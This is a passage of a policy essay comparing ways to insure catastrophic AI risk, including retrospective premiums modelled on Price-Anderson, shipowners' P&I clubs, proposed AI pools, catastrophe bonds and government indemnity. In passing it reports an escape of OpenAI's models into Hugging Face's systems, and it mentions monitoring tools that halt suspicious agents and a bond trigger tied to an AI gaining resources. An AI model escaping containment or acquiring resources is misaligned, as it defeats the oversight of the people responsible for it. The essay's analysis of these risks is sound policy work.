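Equal charges are easy to calculate, but D owes two and a half times as much as it would if charged by size. Price-Anderson can use equal charges because it charges by the reactor, so bigger companies usually pay more. Congress still had to decide what counts as a reactor. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each. If each were charged separately, the total could reach $995.6 million, including the surcharge. The law treats them as one reactor, which limits the total to $165.9 million. Reactors below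 100 megawatts are exempt from retrospective premiums. If an AI law charged by the model, deciding what counts as one model would be harder, because developers release many versions of a model and could change how they count them.

Charging by size puts most of the cost on the companies that earn the most and can probably best afford it, but it doesn't reward A for its better safeguards. Charging by risk does, and it gives D a reason to improve. However, the riskiest developer may also be one of the poorest, and D might be unable to pay its $10.5 billion bill.

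Friedman wants to charge by risk and suggests estimating it from each developer's computing power, its revenue from AI products and the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in its models. Friedman's shorter account of the proposal, *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, mentions only computing power and revenue. All these measures reflect size, so Developer A could lower its charge by building smaller models or selling less, but not by spending $1 billion on better safeguards. The formula would therefore produce bills much closer to the table's charge by size than to its charge by risk.

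A size-based formula could still discourage developers from expanding too fast, as Trout argues about crude insurance premiums. But a small model can be dangerous too, so the parameter count has the same weakness that Friedman finds in government rules. Friedman offers the formula as an approximation and compares it to the one used by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks according to both financial and risk measures. An AI formula could similarly include safety test results. However, CSIS finds that there is still no widely accepted way to assess an AI system's risk in terms an insurer could price. Developers facing bills in the billions would also contest any method that went against them.

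The law would also have to settle who bears the loss if a peer cannot pay. If D failed to pay its $3.5 billion under the charge by size, the others might have to cover it in proportion to their own shares, which would raise A's bill from $14 billion to about $15.6 billion. Otherwise, the victims would lose the $3.5 billion. Price-Anderson makes each operator responsible only for its own premiums. The choice could matter more for AI, because there are only a few developers and one missing payment could be a large part of the total.

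Membership matters for the same reason. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026, offers one possible test. According to CSIS, it defines large frontier developers as companies that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. If a shared liability law used this test, a start-up with a dangerous model and few sales would not have to contribute, even though the others might have to pay for a catastrophe it caused. If the law covered damage done by smaller companies but required only larger ones to contribute, the larger ones would be paying for a risk that the formula did not measure.

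### What a cap would do

If the peers' duty to pay had no limit, victims in the example would receive the full $60 billion, assuming every peer paid. If the law capped each peer's premium at $2 billion, the four would pay $8 billion of the missing $35 billion. With the responsible developer's $25 billion, victims would receive $33 billion, leaving them $27 billion short.

The cap would also make the choice of formula irrelevant in the worst disasters. Under the charge by size, A would reach its $2 billion limit at a shortfall of $5 billion, and D, with a 10% share, would reach it at $20 billion. Above that, all four would owe $2 billion, even though A has four times D's revenue. Charging by risk would make no difference at $35 billion either, since every bill in the table is well above the cap. A limit on the total would avoid this. If the four together owed at most $20 billion, the charge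 by size would still divide that amount into $8 billion, $6 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion.

Without some limit on what each developer can be charged, one with excellent safeguards could go bankrupt because of an accident it could not have prevented, and investors might avoid the whole industry. Trout argues that if a developer's liability were unlimited, insuring it against its own catastrophes would be prohibitively expensive, because the risks are so large and uncertain. The same problem would arise for a mutual that insured developers against one another's bills. But a low cap reduces what peers stand to lose, and Friedman relies on that possible loss to make them watch one another.

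A cap on the peers' payments is also different from a cap on the responsible developer's liability. Price-Anderson has both. Suppose a law copied both caps, with $500 million of private insurance and a maximum premium of $2 billion for each of five developers, including the one responsible. Total liability could not exceed $10.5 billion. If the responsible developer could pay $25 billion, it would still owe only $2 billion beyond its insurance, and victims would receive less than half of what they could collect from it without the scheme. Trout avoids this by setting the cap on liability well above what the developer could pay.

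Victims would also have to wait if the law limited yearly payments as strictly as Price-Anderson does. Nuclear operators do not have to pay more than about 16% of their maximum premium in a year. At that rate, A could take more than six years to pay its uncapped share of $14 billion.

### Proposals with a government layer on top

Friedman's scheme does not need public money, but other writers would have the government pay for damage beyond what the industry could cover. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes such a framework, modeled on Price-Anderson. In a short essay on nuclear insurance and AI, Aashish Reddy similarly proposes keeping all the layers of the nuclear system, with private insurance first, then charges on every developer, and then government money.

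Reddy gives more weight than Friedman does to inspections by private insurers. Reactors were easier to assess than AI models, because their designs were fairly stable and physics limited the ways they could fail. Reddy thinks insurers would need standard safety evaluations and better ways to examine how a model works internally.

Proving who caused the damage would also be harder than after a reactor leak, when the source is usually clear. If several people used an AI model's answers at different stages of making a biological weapon, a court might struggle to connect the developer to the attack. Reddy recommends transparency rules that would let investigators reconstruct what happened, along with legal presumptions in the victims' favour. These measures would also help Friedman's scheme, because the other developers would owe nothing until a court had held one developer liable. Reddy would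 also apply the rules to companies and their general conduct rather than rely on measures such as the computing power used to train a model.

Reddy argues that without a government layer, developers would spend too little on preventing disasters that would bankrupt them anyway. But public money would compensate victims without costing the responsible developer anything more, so it would not by itself make that developer more careful. The better argument for a government layer is that victims need to be paid, and no group of companies could pay for something like an engineered pandemic.

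The CSIS paper, by Gregory Allen, recommends a federal layer above an industry-funded one. Allen prefers the nuclear industry's Price-Anderson Act as a model over the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares large terrorism losses with insurers. This is partly because Trout and colleagues warn that the terrorism programme is in practice a subsidy and may encourage carelessness. Under the nuclear model, the industry's money would run out before the government paid, so insurers and developers would still lose money if they failed to prevent a disaster.

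Allen repeats the figures that Trout and colleagues suggest: about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. In the $60 billion example, the government would have to pay $39.5 billion if the pool held $20 billion and nobody drew on the responsible developer's other assets. Friedman would take $25 billion from the developer first and the rest from its peers. Allen does not propose a formula for dividing the industry's share.

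Allen also wants Congress to prepare the federal layer now but delay putting it into effect until there is enough data in a national database of AI incidents to decide how large it should be. Allen says that if AI turns out to be insurable, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. The government would spend nothing in that case, but the promise of public money could still lower what developers pay for insurance. Critics of Price-Anderson make the same complaint about its liability limit. The first catastrophe could also happen while Congress is waiting for data. A charge on other developers alone could start sooner, because dividing the bill for a catastrophe that has already happened doesn't require predicting losses.

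Allen is more cautious than Reddy about the comparison with nuclear power. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors at known locations under one federal regulator, and an accident at one plant is a single local event, whereas a defective AI model could cause scattered losses. Allen therefore wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total losses must be and who certifies that the scheme applies. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers disputed whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's highest court was due to hear the case.

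## The case for clubs on the shipowners' model

The Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear operators to pay for one another's accidents. Shipowners began doing this voluntarily more than a century earlier, through mutuals known as protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs. Romana Afroze, a researcher at the Center for AI and Digital Policy and Widener University Delaware Law School, proposes similar mutuals for AI. Their membership would be much wider than Trout's, because banks, hospitals and employers that use AI would join alongside the companies that supply it.

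### How the clubs began and what they cover

In Britain, the Merchant Shipping Act of 1854 exposed shipowners to new claims over injuries to crew and passengers and damage to other people's property. Marine insurers did not want to cover these claims, because a single accident could be ruinous and they had too little experience to set a price. Shipowners therefore formed the first club in 1855, as Afroze (2026) recounts in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*. By the end of the century, several clubs had agreed to share their largest claims with one another.

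The clubs cover what a shipowner owes others for injury, pollution and damaged cargo, according to The Royal Gazette. Owners insure the ship itself separately. Twelve clubs make up the International Group, which insures about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

Shipowners own the clubs but mostly leave the daily work to professionals. At London P&I, one of the twelve clubs, a committee of 22 members' representatives advises the board on premiums and the payment of large claims, while a management company handles the insurance (*Annual Report 2026*, 2026).

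### Who would pay a $2.8 billion claim

In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore and brought it down. The clubs now put the cost at more than $2.8 billion, their largest claim ever, according to *MV Dali pushes P&I market into uncharted overspill territory* (Rosanes, 2026). The table divides a new claim of exactly $2.8 billion under the 2026/27 terms in Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025).

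| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The shipowner's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All twelve clubs | $90 million |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | The clubs' joint captive, then reinsurers | $2.25 billion |
| $2.35 billion to $2.8 billion | Reinsurers, under a separate "overspill" contract | $450 million |

The twelve clubs compete for members but share the second part of the claim through a pool. Each club's share depends on the amount and kind of business it has. London P&I had only one claim large enough for the pool in 2025/26, yet it contributed $14.3 million, about 8% of its premium income, towards other clubs' claims.

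The clubs buy reinsurance together for the rest. Their joint captive, Hydra, pays roughly the first $104 million a year of the claims that reach the main contract. If the $2.8 billion claim were the first to reach it that year, the clubs and Hydra would pay about $204 million and outside reinsurers about $2.6 billion, or 93%. Shipowners share one another's losses up to a point, but for a catastrophe they rely mainly on reinsurance they buy jointly.

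The reinsurance ends at $3.35 billion. Above that, the clubs would make an overspill call on their members. The call would apply to every ship insured on mutual terms on the date of the accident, so an owner could not normally avoid it by leaving the club afterwards. The Swedish Club's *Rule 24 Overspill calls* describes an exception in which claims reported after that year's accounts have closed fall on ships insured at a later date.

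A ship's overspill call depends on its limitation fund, the most its owner would owe for property damage under a 1976 treaty on shipowners' liability. Skuld's *Circular to all members* gives the maximum call as 2.5% of that fund, so the owner of a ship with a $10 million fund would pay no more than $250,000. Afroze estimates that the system could pay up to about $9 billion for one claim. It can raise that much from small calls because thousands of ships would contribute. An American nuclear operator, by contrast, could owe $158 million per reactor.

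The clubs have never made an overspill call. The *Dali* claim was the first to exceed the main reinsurance contract, but about $300 million of the overspill reinsurance in force at the time of the accident was still unused in September 2026. The broker Gallagher's *P&I Mid-Year Review 2026* (2026) predicts that the claim will grow further.

One reinsurer at first refused to pay $180 million of its share. The clubs paid in its place until it agreed to cover the claim, which they could do because they had $6.8 billion in free reserves, money beyond what they expect to need for claims. In Intelligent Insurer's *The Dali claim showed just how resilient the re/insurance is*, Matt Jenkins, a broker at Gallagher Re, said the accident had proved the system's resilience. His firm makes its money arranging reinsurance, but the record so far supports his view. A new AI mutual would have no such reserves,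 so a similar dispute could force it to call on its members for money at once.

### How a club controls its members

Sharing losses does not by itself make a shipowner careful. Afroze suggests that sharing removes moral hazard, because everyone pays when one member has a large claim. But in a club with hundreds of members, an owner who skimps on maintenance keeps all the savings and bears only a small part of the resulting claim. The clubs therefore need other ways to encourage care.

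The London P&I club inspects more than 250 ships a year, comparing their procedures, equipment and records with industry standards. To stay insured, members must also train their crews and comply with safety and environmental rules. Clubs generally require a ship to remain certified by a classification society, a private body that sets technical standards for ships and checks that owners meet them.

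Clubs also charge more to owners with bad records. West P&I announced that it would adjust rates and terms for these owners in 2026/27. It also raised its smaller deductibles by 10%.

The clubs price their collective reinsurance more crudely, by a ship's size and type. For 2026/27 the rate for container ships rose by 15% to about $1.02 per ton, while the rates for other types fell or stayed the same. The owner of a 100,000-ton container ship would pay about $102,000, roughly $13,000 more than before. The clubs' reinsurance committee based the changes on each type's past claims, so owners of well-run container ships pay the increase too.

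A club can refuse to insure a ship, which is a serious threat because many countries require ships to carry liability insurance and the twelve clubs dominate the market. But a dangerous ship that is refused cover may keep sailing outside the clubs' reach, without becoming any safer. The Maritime Executive's *Though Balance Sheets are Strong, P&I Clubs Face Risk From Major Casualties* reports that insurers worry about uninsured risks from the "shadow fleet", ships that trade outside the mainstream system, often to evade sanctions.

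A member who leaves can still owe calls for the years in which the club insured it, unless it pays a release call to end that obligation. West P&I has set its release call for 2026/27 at 15%. If it charges this on the year's premium, as is usual, an owner with a $1 million premium would pay $150,000. This stops members from buying cheap cover in good years and then leaving to avoid later calls.

The Shipowners' Club, itself a member of the International Group, acknowledges that owners often cite the risk of calls as a reason for moving to fixed-premium commercial insurers. An AI developer would probably be similarly wary of a call that could run into the billions.

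The right to make calls is valuable to a club even if the club never makes one. In April 2026, British regulators let London P&I count $61.6 million of possible calls as capital, on top of its free reserves of $192.4 million. Similar treatment might help an AI mutual start with less money, but a regulator would first have to be satisfied that the mutual's few members could pay the calls.

### Whether the clubs make ships safer

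Afroze credits the clubs with substantial improvements in safety at sea, through standards for inspections, crew training and pollution response, but cites no data. The clubs themselves offer little evidence. In a 2026 update, the UK P&I Club attributed a fall in the cost of its own claims partly to loss prevention, but also to its choice of which risks to insure. A club can cut its claims by turning away bad ships without making any ship safer. London P&I's 250 inspections a year don't show how many accidents were prevented.

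Claims also vary too much from year to year to show whether an inspection programme works, since a successful programme could easily coincide with an expensive year. London P&I's annual cost for P&I claims, as estimated at the end of each policy year, ranged from $43 million to $123.5 million between 2020/21 and 2025/26.

The larger difficulty is that others also inspect ships. Government inspectors board foreign ships in port and can detain unsafe ones. Classification societies survey the hull and machinery throughout a ship's life. A shipowner who repairs a faulty engine may do so because of a club's inspection, fear of detention or the need to keep the ship's certificate. Better navigation equipment and stricter international rules have also made shipping safer over the same decades.

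A researcher could separate these effects by comparing ships a club had inspected with similar ships it had not, all visiting the same ports and certified by the same societies. The comparison would be most convincing if the club had chosen at random which ships to inspect. Comparing insured ships with those outside the clubs would be much less useful, because the clubs insure nearly the whole fleet and the rest includes ships they would not accept.

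Clubs inspect ships, charge members with bad records more and refuse cover to some shipowners. This plausibly prevents some accidents, but nobody cited here has measured how many. Clubs also get help from port inspectors and classification societies. AI has no established equivalent of either, so an AI mutual would have to do much more of the checking itself.

### Afroze's pools for AI

Afroze is mainly concerned with agentic AI, systems that pursue goals and act with little human supervision. Afroze argues that a chatbot's wrong answer is a manageable risk, but that an agent that trades shares or changes code can do great damage before anyone notices.

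Afroze gives three reasons why ordinary insurance does not suit such systems. Insurance is meant for accidents, but an AI system that rejects qualified job applicants may do so because of how its developer trained it. Insurers need records of past losses, but few exist for AI, and those quickly go out of date. Companies can greatly change their risk through testing and human oversight, which insurers struggle to assess. Those with the weakest safeguards are then the most eager to buy cover, a problem called adverse selection.

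The lack of records is the most serious of these problems. Insurers already cover faulty designs through product liability policies, and they cover drivers and factory owners who can change their own risk. They can do this when they can observe how careful a customer is. AI is therefore hard to insure more because insurers have trouble seeing how careful developers are than because developers can change their own risk.

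Afroze would begin with separate pools for financial services, healthcare and human resources, because a misdiagnosis and a biased hiring decision require different expertise. Each pool would include both vendors and deployers, the organisations that use the vendors' systems. Membership would be compulsory above a certain scale, such as 10,000 AI-assisted employment decisions a year for a deployer or 100,000 credit applications for a vendor. Compulsory membership would prevent adverse selection by bringing in careful companies as well as reckless ones. Membership could start as voluntary and become compulsory over several years.

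Members would pay according to how widely and how safely they used AI. The formula would be published, so a company could work out in advance what it would save by improving its safeguards. Every member would need written testing procedures, incident reporting and human review of important decisions. Those that also had outside audits and continuous monitoring could pay less. Boards elected by vendors and deployers would set the rules, and professional managers would assess members and help them with bias tests and security audits. The pool could suspend a member's cover until the member fixed its failings.

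Suspension would be a harsh penalty if the law required cover, since a hospital might have to switch off its diagnostic AI. The pool would then have much of the power of a licensing agency. If the hospital kept using the system, its patients could lose the protection the pool was supposed to provide.

Afroze's pools would also cover more than the shipowners' clubs, which pay what a member legally owes. A person harmed by AI would apply directly to the pool and would not have to prove fault. For example, the pool might pay a fixed amount for discrimination in hiring, then recover the money from the member if it had been negligent or had hidden a known flaw. Victims would be paid sooner and more consistently, but the pool would also pay for harms that no court would have blamed on a member, which would raise all members' contributions.

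For large losses, Afroze suggests copying the clubs' layers. Each pool might pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover the rest. Suppose the three pools shared equally and one had a $500 million claim. It would pay $200 million and the other two would pay $150 million each. But if the same faulty model caused a $500 million claim in each pool, each would pay $500 million, the same as without sharing. Separate pools help only if their members do not have large losses at the same time, and a bank, a hospital and a recruiter may all rely on the same model.

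### What AI companies have in common with shipowners

AI deployers resemble shipowners more than frontier developers do. There are thousands of deployers, and most could do only limited damage. There are only a few frontier developers, and a catastrophe caused by any one of them could be too large for the rest to share. A pool could roughly measure deployers' exposure by counting hiring decisions or credit applications, as shipowners' clubs use tonnage. But deployers' losses are less independent than shipowners', because many deployers rely on the same few models.

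Deployers are also beginning to build a record of losses. Afroze cites SafeRent Solutions, which paid $2.3 million to settle a housing discrimination case over its tenant-screening algorithm. With enough such cases, a pool could estimate the cost of common failures, though a new model could soon make the estimates obsolete. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by frontier models.

The history of the clubs is somewhat encouraging, because shipowners also had little data in 1855. A mutual can start with a rough price and call on its members for more money if that proves too low, whereas a commercial insurer that guesses wrong loses its own money. This is Afroze's best argument for mutuals over ordinary insurance, but it depends on the early mistakes being small enough for members to afford.

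The law limits shipowners' liability in ways that hardly exist for AI. The 1976 treaty ties an owner's liability to the size of the ship. The United States relies on an 1851 law that can limit an owner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident. The *Dali*'s owner and manager invoked it but still settled with Maryland for $2.25 billion, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). Such limits make claims more predictable but don't guarantee that they will be small.

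A 1927 Supreme Court decision has protected the *Dali* companies more clearly. It generally bars negligence claims for purely economic losses, such as lost profits, unless the claimant's own property was damaged. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* reported that in August 2026 a federal judge relied on it to dismiss claims by businesses that the blocked harbour had disrupted and by dockworkers who had lost work. Many American states apply similar rules on land, so an AI developer might also escape some claims for lost business. But no treaty or federal statute caps what a developer could owe for deaths or physical damage.

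Reinsurance may be the hardest part of the shipowners' system to copy. The owner of the 100,000-ton container ship pays about $102,000 a year towards joint reinsurance of more than $3 billion, while the insurers who spoke to Trout would want at least $18 million a year for $300 million of AI catastrophe cover. Marine cover costs each owner less because many ships share the cost and reinsurers have long experience of marine claims. Afroze's plan assumes that reinsurers would cover AI losses above $500 million, but many insurers are seeking permission to exclude AI altogether. Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds as another source of money. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose some or all of their capital if a specified disaster happens, so they too would need a way to estimate how likely that is.

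## The case against pooling developers' risks

The proposals for mutuals, clubs and retrospective premiums all assume that companies that share losses will find ways to prevent them. Some scholars have similar hopes for ordinary insurance. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, condensed from a 2012 article by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that good regulation requires costly information about how companies behave. Government officials have no special advantage in gathering it, and their pay does not depend on results, whereas an insurer loses money if it misjudges a customer.

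Critics reply that insurers seldom use this advantage to make anyone safer. According to Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance*, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often fail to reduce risk and that their overall effect on loss prevention is negative. They see even a deductible as an absence of insurance. A developer that pays the first $10 million of any claim is careful about that $10 million because it has no insurance for it. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal. But the critics are right that an insurer makes the public safer only if its customers become more careful than they would have been without insurance.

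### The record of cyber insurance

The critics' main precedent for AI is insurance against computer breaches. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand this market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked, give discounts to companies that adopted them, and update the terms every year. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) describe how the market fell short of these hopes.

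Most insurers sent customers long questionnaires but did not test the customers' computer systems. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Insurers that asked for more risked losing customers to less demanding competitors. Most therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security could expect to pay about the same as before.

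Insurers also struggled to learn which defences worked. Companies kept many attacks secret, and because lawyers tried to avoid creating evidence, even an insurer's own claims files might not show what protections a customer had used. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff's *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

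Schwarcz and Wolff expect most AI risks to be even harder to insure, except for frequent and visible harms such as self-driving car crashes. Experts agree on little about how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming. Some incidents would never appear in an insurer's data. If a criminal used a model to find a flaw in a company's software and write code to exploit it, the company and its insurer might never learn that AI had played a part. Insurers often refuse to cover such risks, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal".

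The main reply is that a developers' mutual could assess its members more closely than a cyber insurer assesses its customers. Cyber insurers compete to sell mostly small policies to many companies, so they have little reason to study any one closely. A mutual might have only five members, employ engineers who understood their systems, and face no competitor that could undercut it. Trout also cites studies of pollution insurance. Cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, but cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to make them more careful.

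Even the critics accept part of this reply. Avraham and Porat agree that insurers try to prevent extreme correlated losses, which could bankrupt them. They also say, citing Abraham and Schwarcz, that mutuals are much more willing than investor-owned insurers to prevent losses. So a mutual would probably try harder to prevent losses than cyber insurers did, but it might not know how, because the developers who would run it are themselves unsure how to secure their models.

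Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that insurers can cover a risk without knowing its precise odds. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he points out that they covered satellite launches before they had any record of satellite losses. Insurers could charge more for AI systems that are hard to evaluate, which would reward developers for letting outsiders examine their models.

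But Weil concedes that premiums would reveal little about the worst catastrophes. An insurer that covers up to $2 billion loses $2 billion whether the damage is $3 billion or $300 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry more about the larger disaster. Weil answers that many precautions, such as containing models during tests and protecting them from theft, help against both smaller and larger disasters. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems in July involved failures that could also lead to much worse harm.

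### Cutting claims without cutting harm

A liability insurer can save money by preventing an accident or by helping its customer avoid paying for one. Avraham and Porat give several examples of insurers choosing a cheaper legal defence over safer practices. After the US Supreme Court narrowed the definition of a "supervisor" in harassment law, insurers' advice to employers focused on making claims easier to defend. Insurance executives helped lead a campaign encouraging doctors to apologise to injured patients, under laws that kept the apologies out of court. These laws cut hospitals' payments to victims by 60%, although apologising does not make later operations safer.

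Suppose an AI insurer expects to pay $100 million a year in claims. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would halve the number of accidents and save the insurer $50 million. A legal team costing $5 million would halve the victims' chance of winning, which would also save $50 million, so the insurer hires the lawyers first. With expected claims now at $50 million, the safeguard would save only $25 million, less than it costs, so the insurer does without it. There are as many accidents as before, and the victims collect half as much.

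Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI insurers could behave in this way, perhaps by requiring symbolic safeguards that help mainly in court. Trout considers such legal manoeuvring the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail and recommends clear, strict liability because it would leave lawyers less to dispute. In the example, if the legal team could cut claims by only 5%, the safeguard would again be worth buying. But lawyers could still argue about whether the model had caused the damage. Mutual ownership would not help, because the members are the companies that victims sue, and a successful defence saves them as much in damages as preventing the accident would.

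Avraham and Porat also claim that insurers as a group benefit from a dangerous world, because people do not insure against risks that have disappeared. They point to car insurers' resistance to self-driving cars, which could shrink car insurance by an estimated 60% by 2050. This objection applies only weakly to a mutual, because its owners gain from lower premiums when the risk falls.

### How one insurer could keep an industry's standards low

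Trout concedes that under negligence law, a mutual covering the whole industry might keep safety standards low. Courts can find a company negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent, a test associated with the American judge Learned Hand. In practice, they mostly compare the company with its competitors.

Suppose five developers belong to one mutual, and none of them uses a new tool that stops AI agents when they behave suspiciously. The tool would cost them $200 million a year in total and prevent an expected $500 million of damage. By Hand's formula, they should all adopt it. But since none of them has, a victim cannot point to a more careful developer. The mutual will probably owe nothing, so paying for the tool would save it almost nothing.

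If one developer adopts the tool anyway, people harmed by the other four can use this as evidence that the tool was available and affordable. As more developers adopt it, those without it look negligent, and the mutual must pay for their accidents. A separate insurer covering only the first developer would not have to pay claims against the others. The mutual covers all five, so it has a reason to discourage the first developer from adopting the tool. It would still want every member to meet the industry's usual standard, because a member that fell short would lose in court.

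Strict liability removes this motive. If its policies were large enough, the mutual would expect to pay $500 million a year without the tool, so it would gain by spending $200 million to avoid that. One developer adopting the tool would also no longer make the others more likely to lose in court.

Trout thinks that under negligence law, a mutual might raise standards if its members' risk was very high or its losses varied too much from year to year. Trout also cites studies in which monopoly insurers invested more in prevention. But one of these studies covers housing insurance in Switzerland, and home insurers normally pay for a fire even if nobody was negligent. That is closer to strict liability, so the study does little to answer the objection.

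Friedman's shared residual liability could create the same problem without an insurer. Under negligence law, developers would owe nothing for a competitor's catastrophe unless a court found the competitor careless. Developers could make that finding less likely by keeping standards low across the industry.

### An overseer owned by the companies it oversees

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil warns that auditors whom developers choose and pay will be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient auditors, but to identify them it would need much of the expertise that it lacks and relies on private auditors to supply.

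Weil prefers insurers because they lose money when they make mistakes. Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods and other products, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. It earned its reputation in the decades when it answered to those insurers, who lost money if a building burned.

A developers' mutual would have money at risk, like those insurers, but it would belong to the companies it was meant to restrain. Its members might all prefer lenient inspections, since each would have to undergo them and the catastrophe might never happen. Trout's requirement for a strong financial rating would make it harder for them to set premiums too low. But the rating measures whether an insurer can pay its claims, so a mutual with plenty of capital could earn an A while requiring little of its members. Weil's proposed rules would therefore be especially useful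 for a mutual. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones, and governments would continue to oversee the extreme risks that premiums do not reflect.

A mutual could also give governments an excuse to delay regulation. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that this happened with cyber insurance. California passed a law in 2002 requiring companies to report breaches of personal data. Congress did not pass a broader law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting. In the meantime, officials hoped insurers would gather the data themselves. Schwarcz and Wolff think earlier reporting would have helped both governments and insurers learn which defences worked.

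Trout agrees that private regulation may displace public regulation but argues that it can also help governments regulate. Insurers can try out a standard that the government later makes compulsory, and the threat of government action can keep private rules strict. The harm reporting, audits and tests that Schwarcz and Wolff want from developers would also give a mutual information it needs to set premiums. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers. A government could require reporting while developers set up a mutual, though the developers might then cite the mutual when lobbying against stricter laws.

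### Selling the risk to investors

Developers could instead transfer some of the risk to people outside the industry. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose doing this with catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money into a company created only to hold it, and the developer would pay them a yearly return called a coupon. If a specified disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards paying for the damage.

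Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is so uncertain, investors would want a coupon of 10% to 14%, which is that 2% plus four to six times that amount. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

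At first, then, the bonds would provide about as much cover for all five developers together as specialist insurers told Trout they might sell to one. They would also cost more than the 6% to 10% those insurers would charge. Their advantage is that the money would be available before a disaster, whereas a mutual might have to collect it from its members afterwards.

Part of the coupon would be a surcharge for poor safety, based on an independent score called the Catastrophic Risk Index. The index would draw on audits and on methods from organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. If a good score reduced the coupon from 14% to 10%, a developer with $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year. That is a modest reward for a company with billions in revenue, though it would grow with the market for these bonds. The index would also need a reliable way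 to compare developers' safety, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that anyone has one.

The bonds would also need a clear rule for when to pay. Waiting for a court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to a certain amount of resources, would allow faster payment but might not indicate a real catastrophe. Alternatively, the bonds could pay out when losses from AI across the industry reached a set total. Nobody would have to prove which developer was responsible, but careless developers would share the cost of their failures with careful ones. AI Frontiers acknowledges this weakness, which pools also have, and suggests that the safety surcharge could reduce it.

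Reti and Weil add that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, it would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also refuse because an AI disaster would probably make technology shares fall just as they lost their money on the bonds. Reti and Weil expect this to put some investors off, although others could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

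### Making the government the insurer

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join the scheme and pay a fee for each training run. Trout wants this fee to reflect risk. The United States, by contrast, has charged nuclear operators for government cover according to a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully.

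To estimate that risk, the government would regularly survey experts, including the developers. Each expert would answer questions such as whether a model of a given size had more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within a year, and predict how others would answer. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay more for answers that were more common than respondents had predicted. If 40% answered yes but respondents had predicted 25% on average, those who said yes would earn a bonus. An expert who knew of a danger could expect more of the others to know of it than the group as a whole predicted, so answering honestly would earn more if most other respondents were honest.

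A developer might still understate the danger to lower its fee. Trout suggests paying larger bonuses, surveying mostly independent experts, and ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. A developer could then no longer lower its fee by hiding a danger. But it could raise its competitors' fees by reporting one, and it might exaggerate the danger to hurt them.

Trout recommends using the fees to help pay for safety research. The government would add more money to projects that more developers supported. Under the recommended formula, if four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million in total. If one developer gave $4 million and nobody else contributed, the government would add nothing.

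Taxpayers would bear any losses beyond the fees, so the scheme would improve safety only if the fees rewarded careful developers. In the 2025 paper, Trout argues that national compensation funds create the worst moral hazard when a fixed tax pays for them, as with the American fund for oil spills. The AI scheme could have a similar weakness. Trout's sample survey question concerns the danger of models trained with a given amount of computing power. Fees based only on answers to such questions would not reward better safeguards, and neither would charges under Friedman's formula.

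| Arrangement | Who bears the loss | Who has reason to monitor developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' mutual | The members, through premiums and calls | The mutual's staff and the other members |
| Shared residual liability | The responsible developer, then its competitors | Competitors |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, up to the amount they put in | Investors, who would rely heavily on the index |
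| Government indemnity | Taxpayers, beyond the fees collected | The government agency in charge |

An investor with 1% of a $500 million bond could lose $5 million, and so would have little reason to study a developer's safeguards in detail. Competitors in a mutual would understand those safeguards better and could lose far more, though each might leave the monitoring to the others. Developers could also use catastrophe bonds to pay a mutual's largest claims. The members might prefer not to ask how strictly the mutual inspected them, but the bond investors would have reason to.

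## Does sharing a rival's losses give a firm reason to monitor it?

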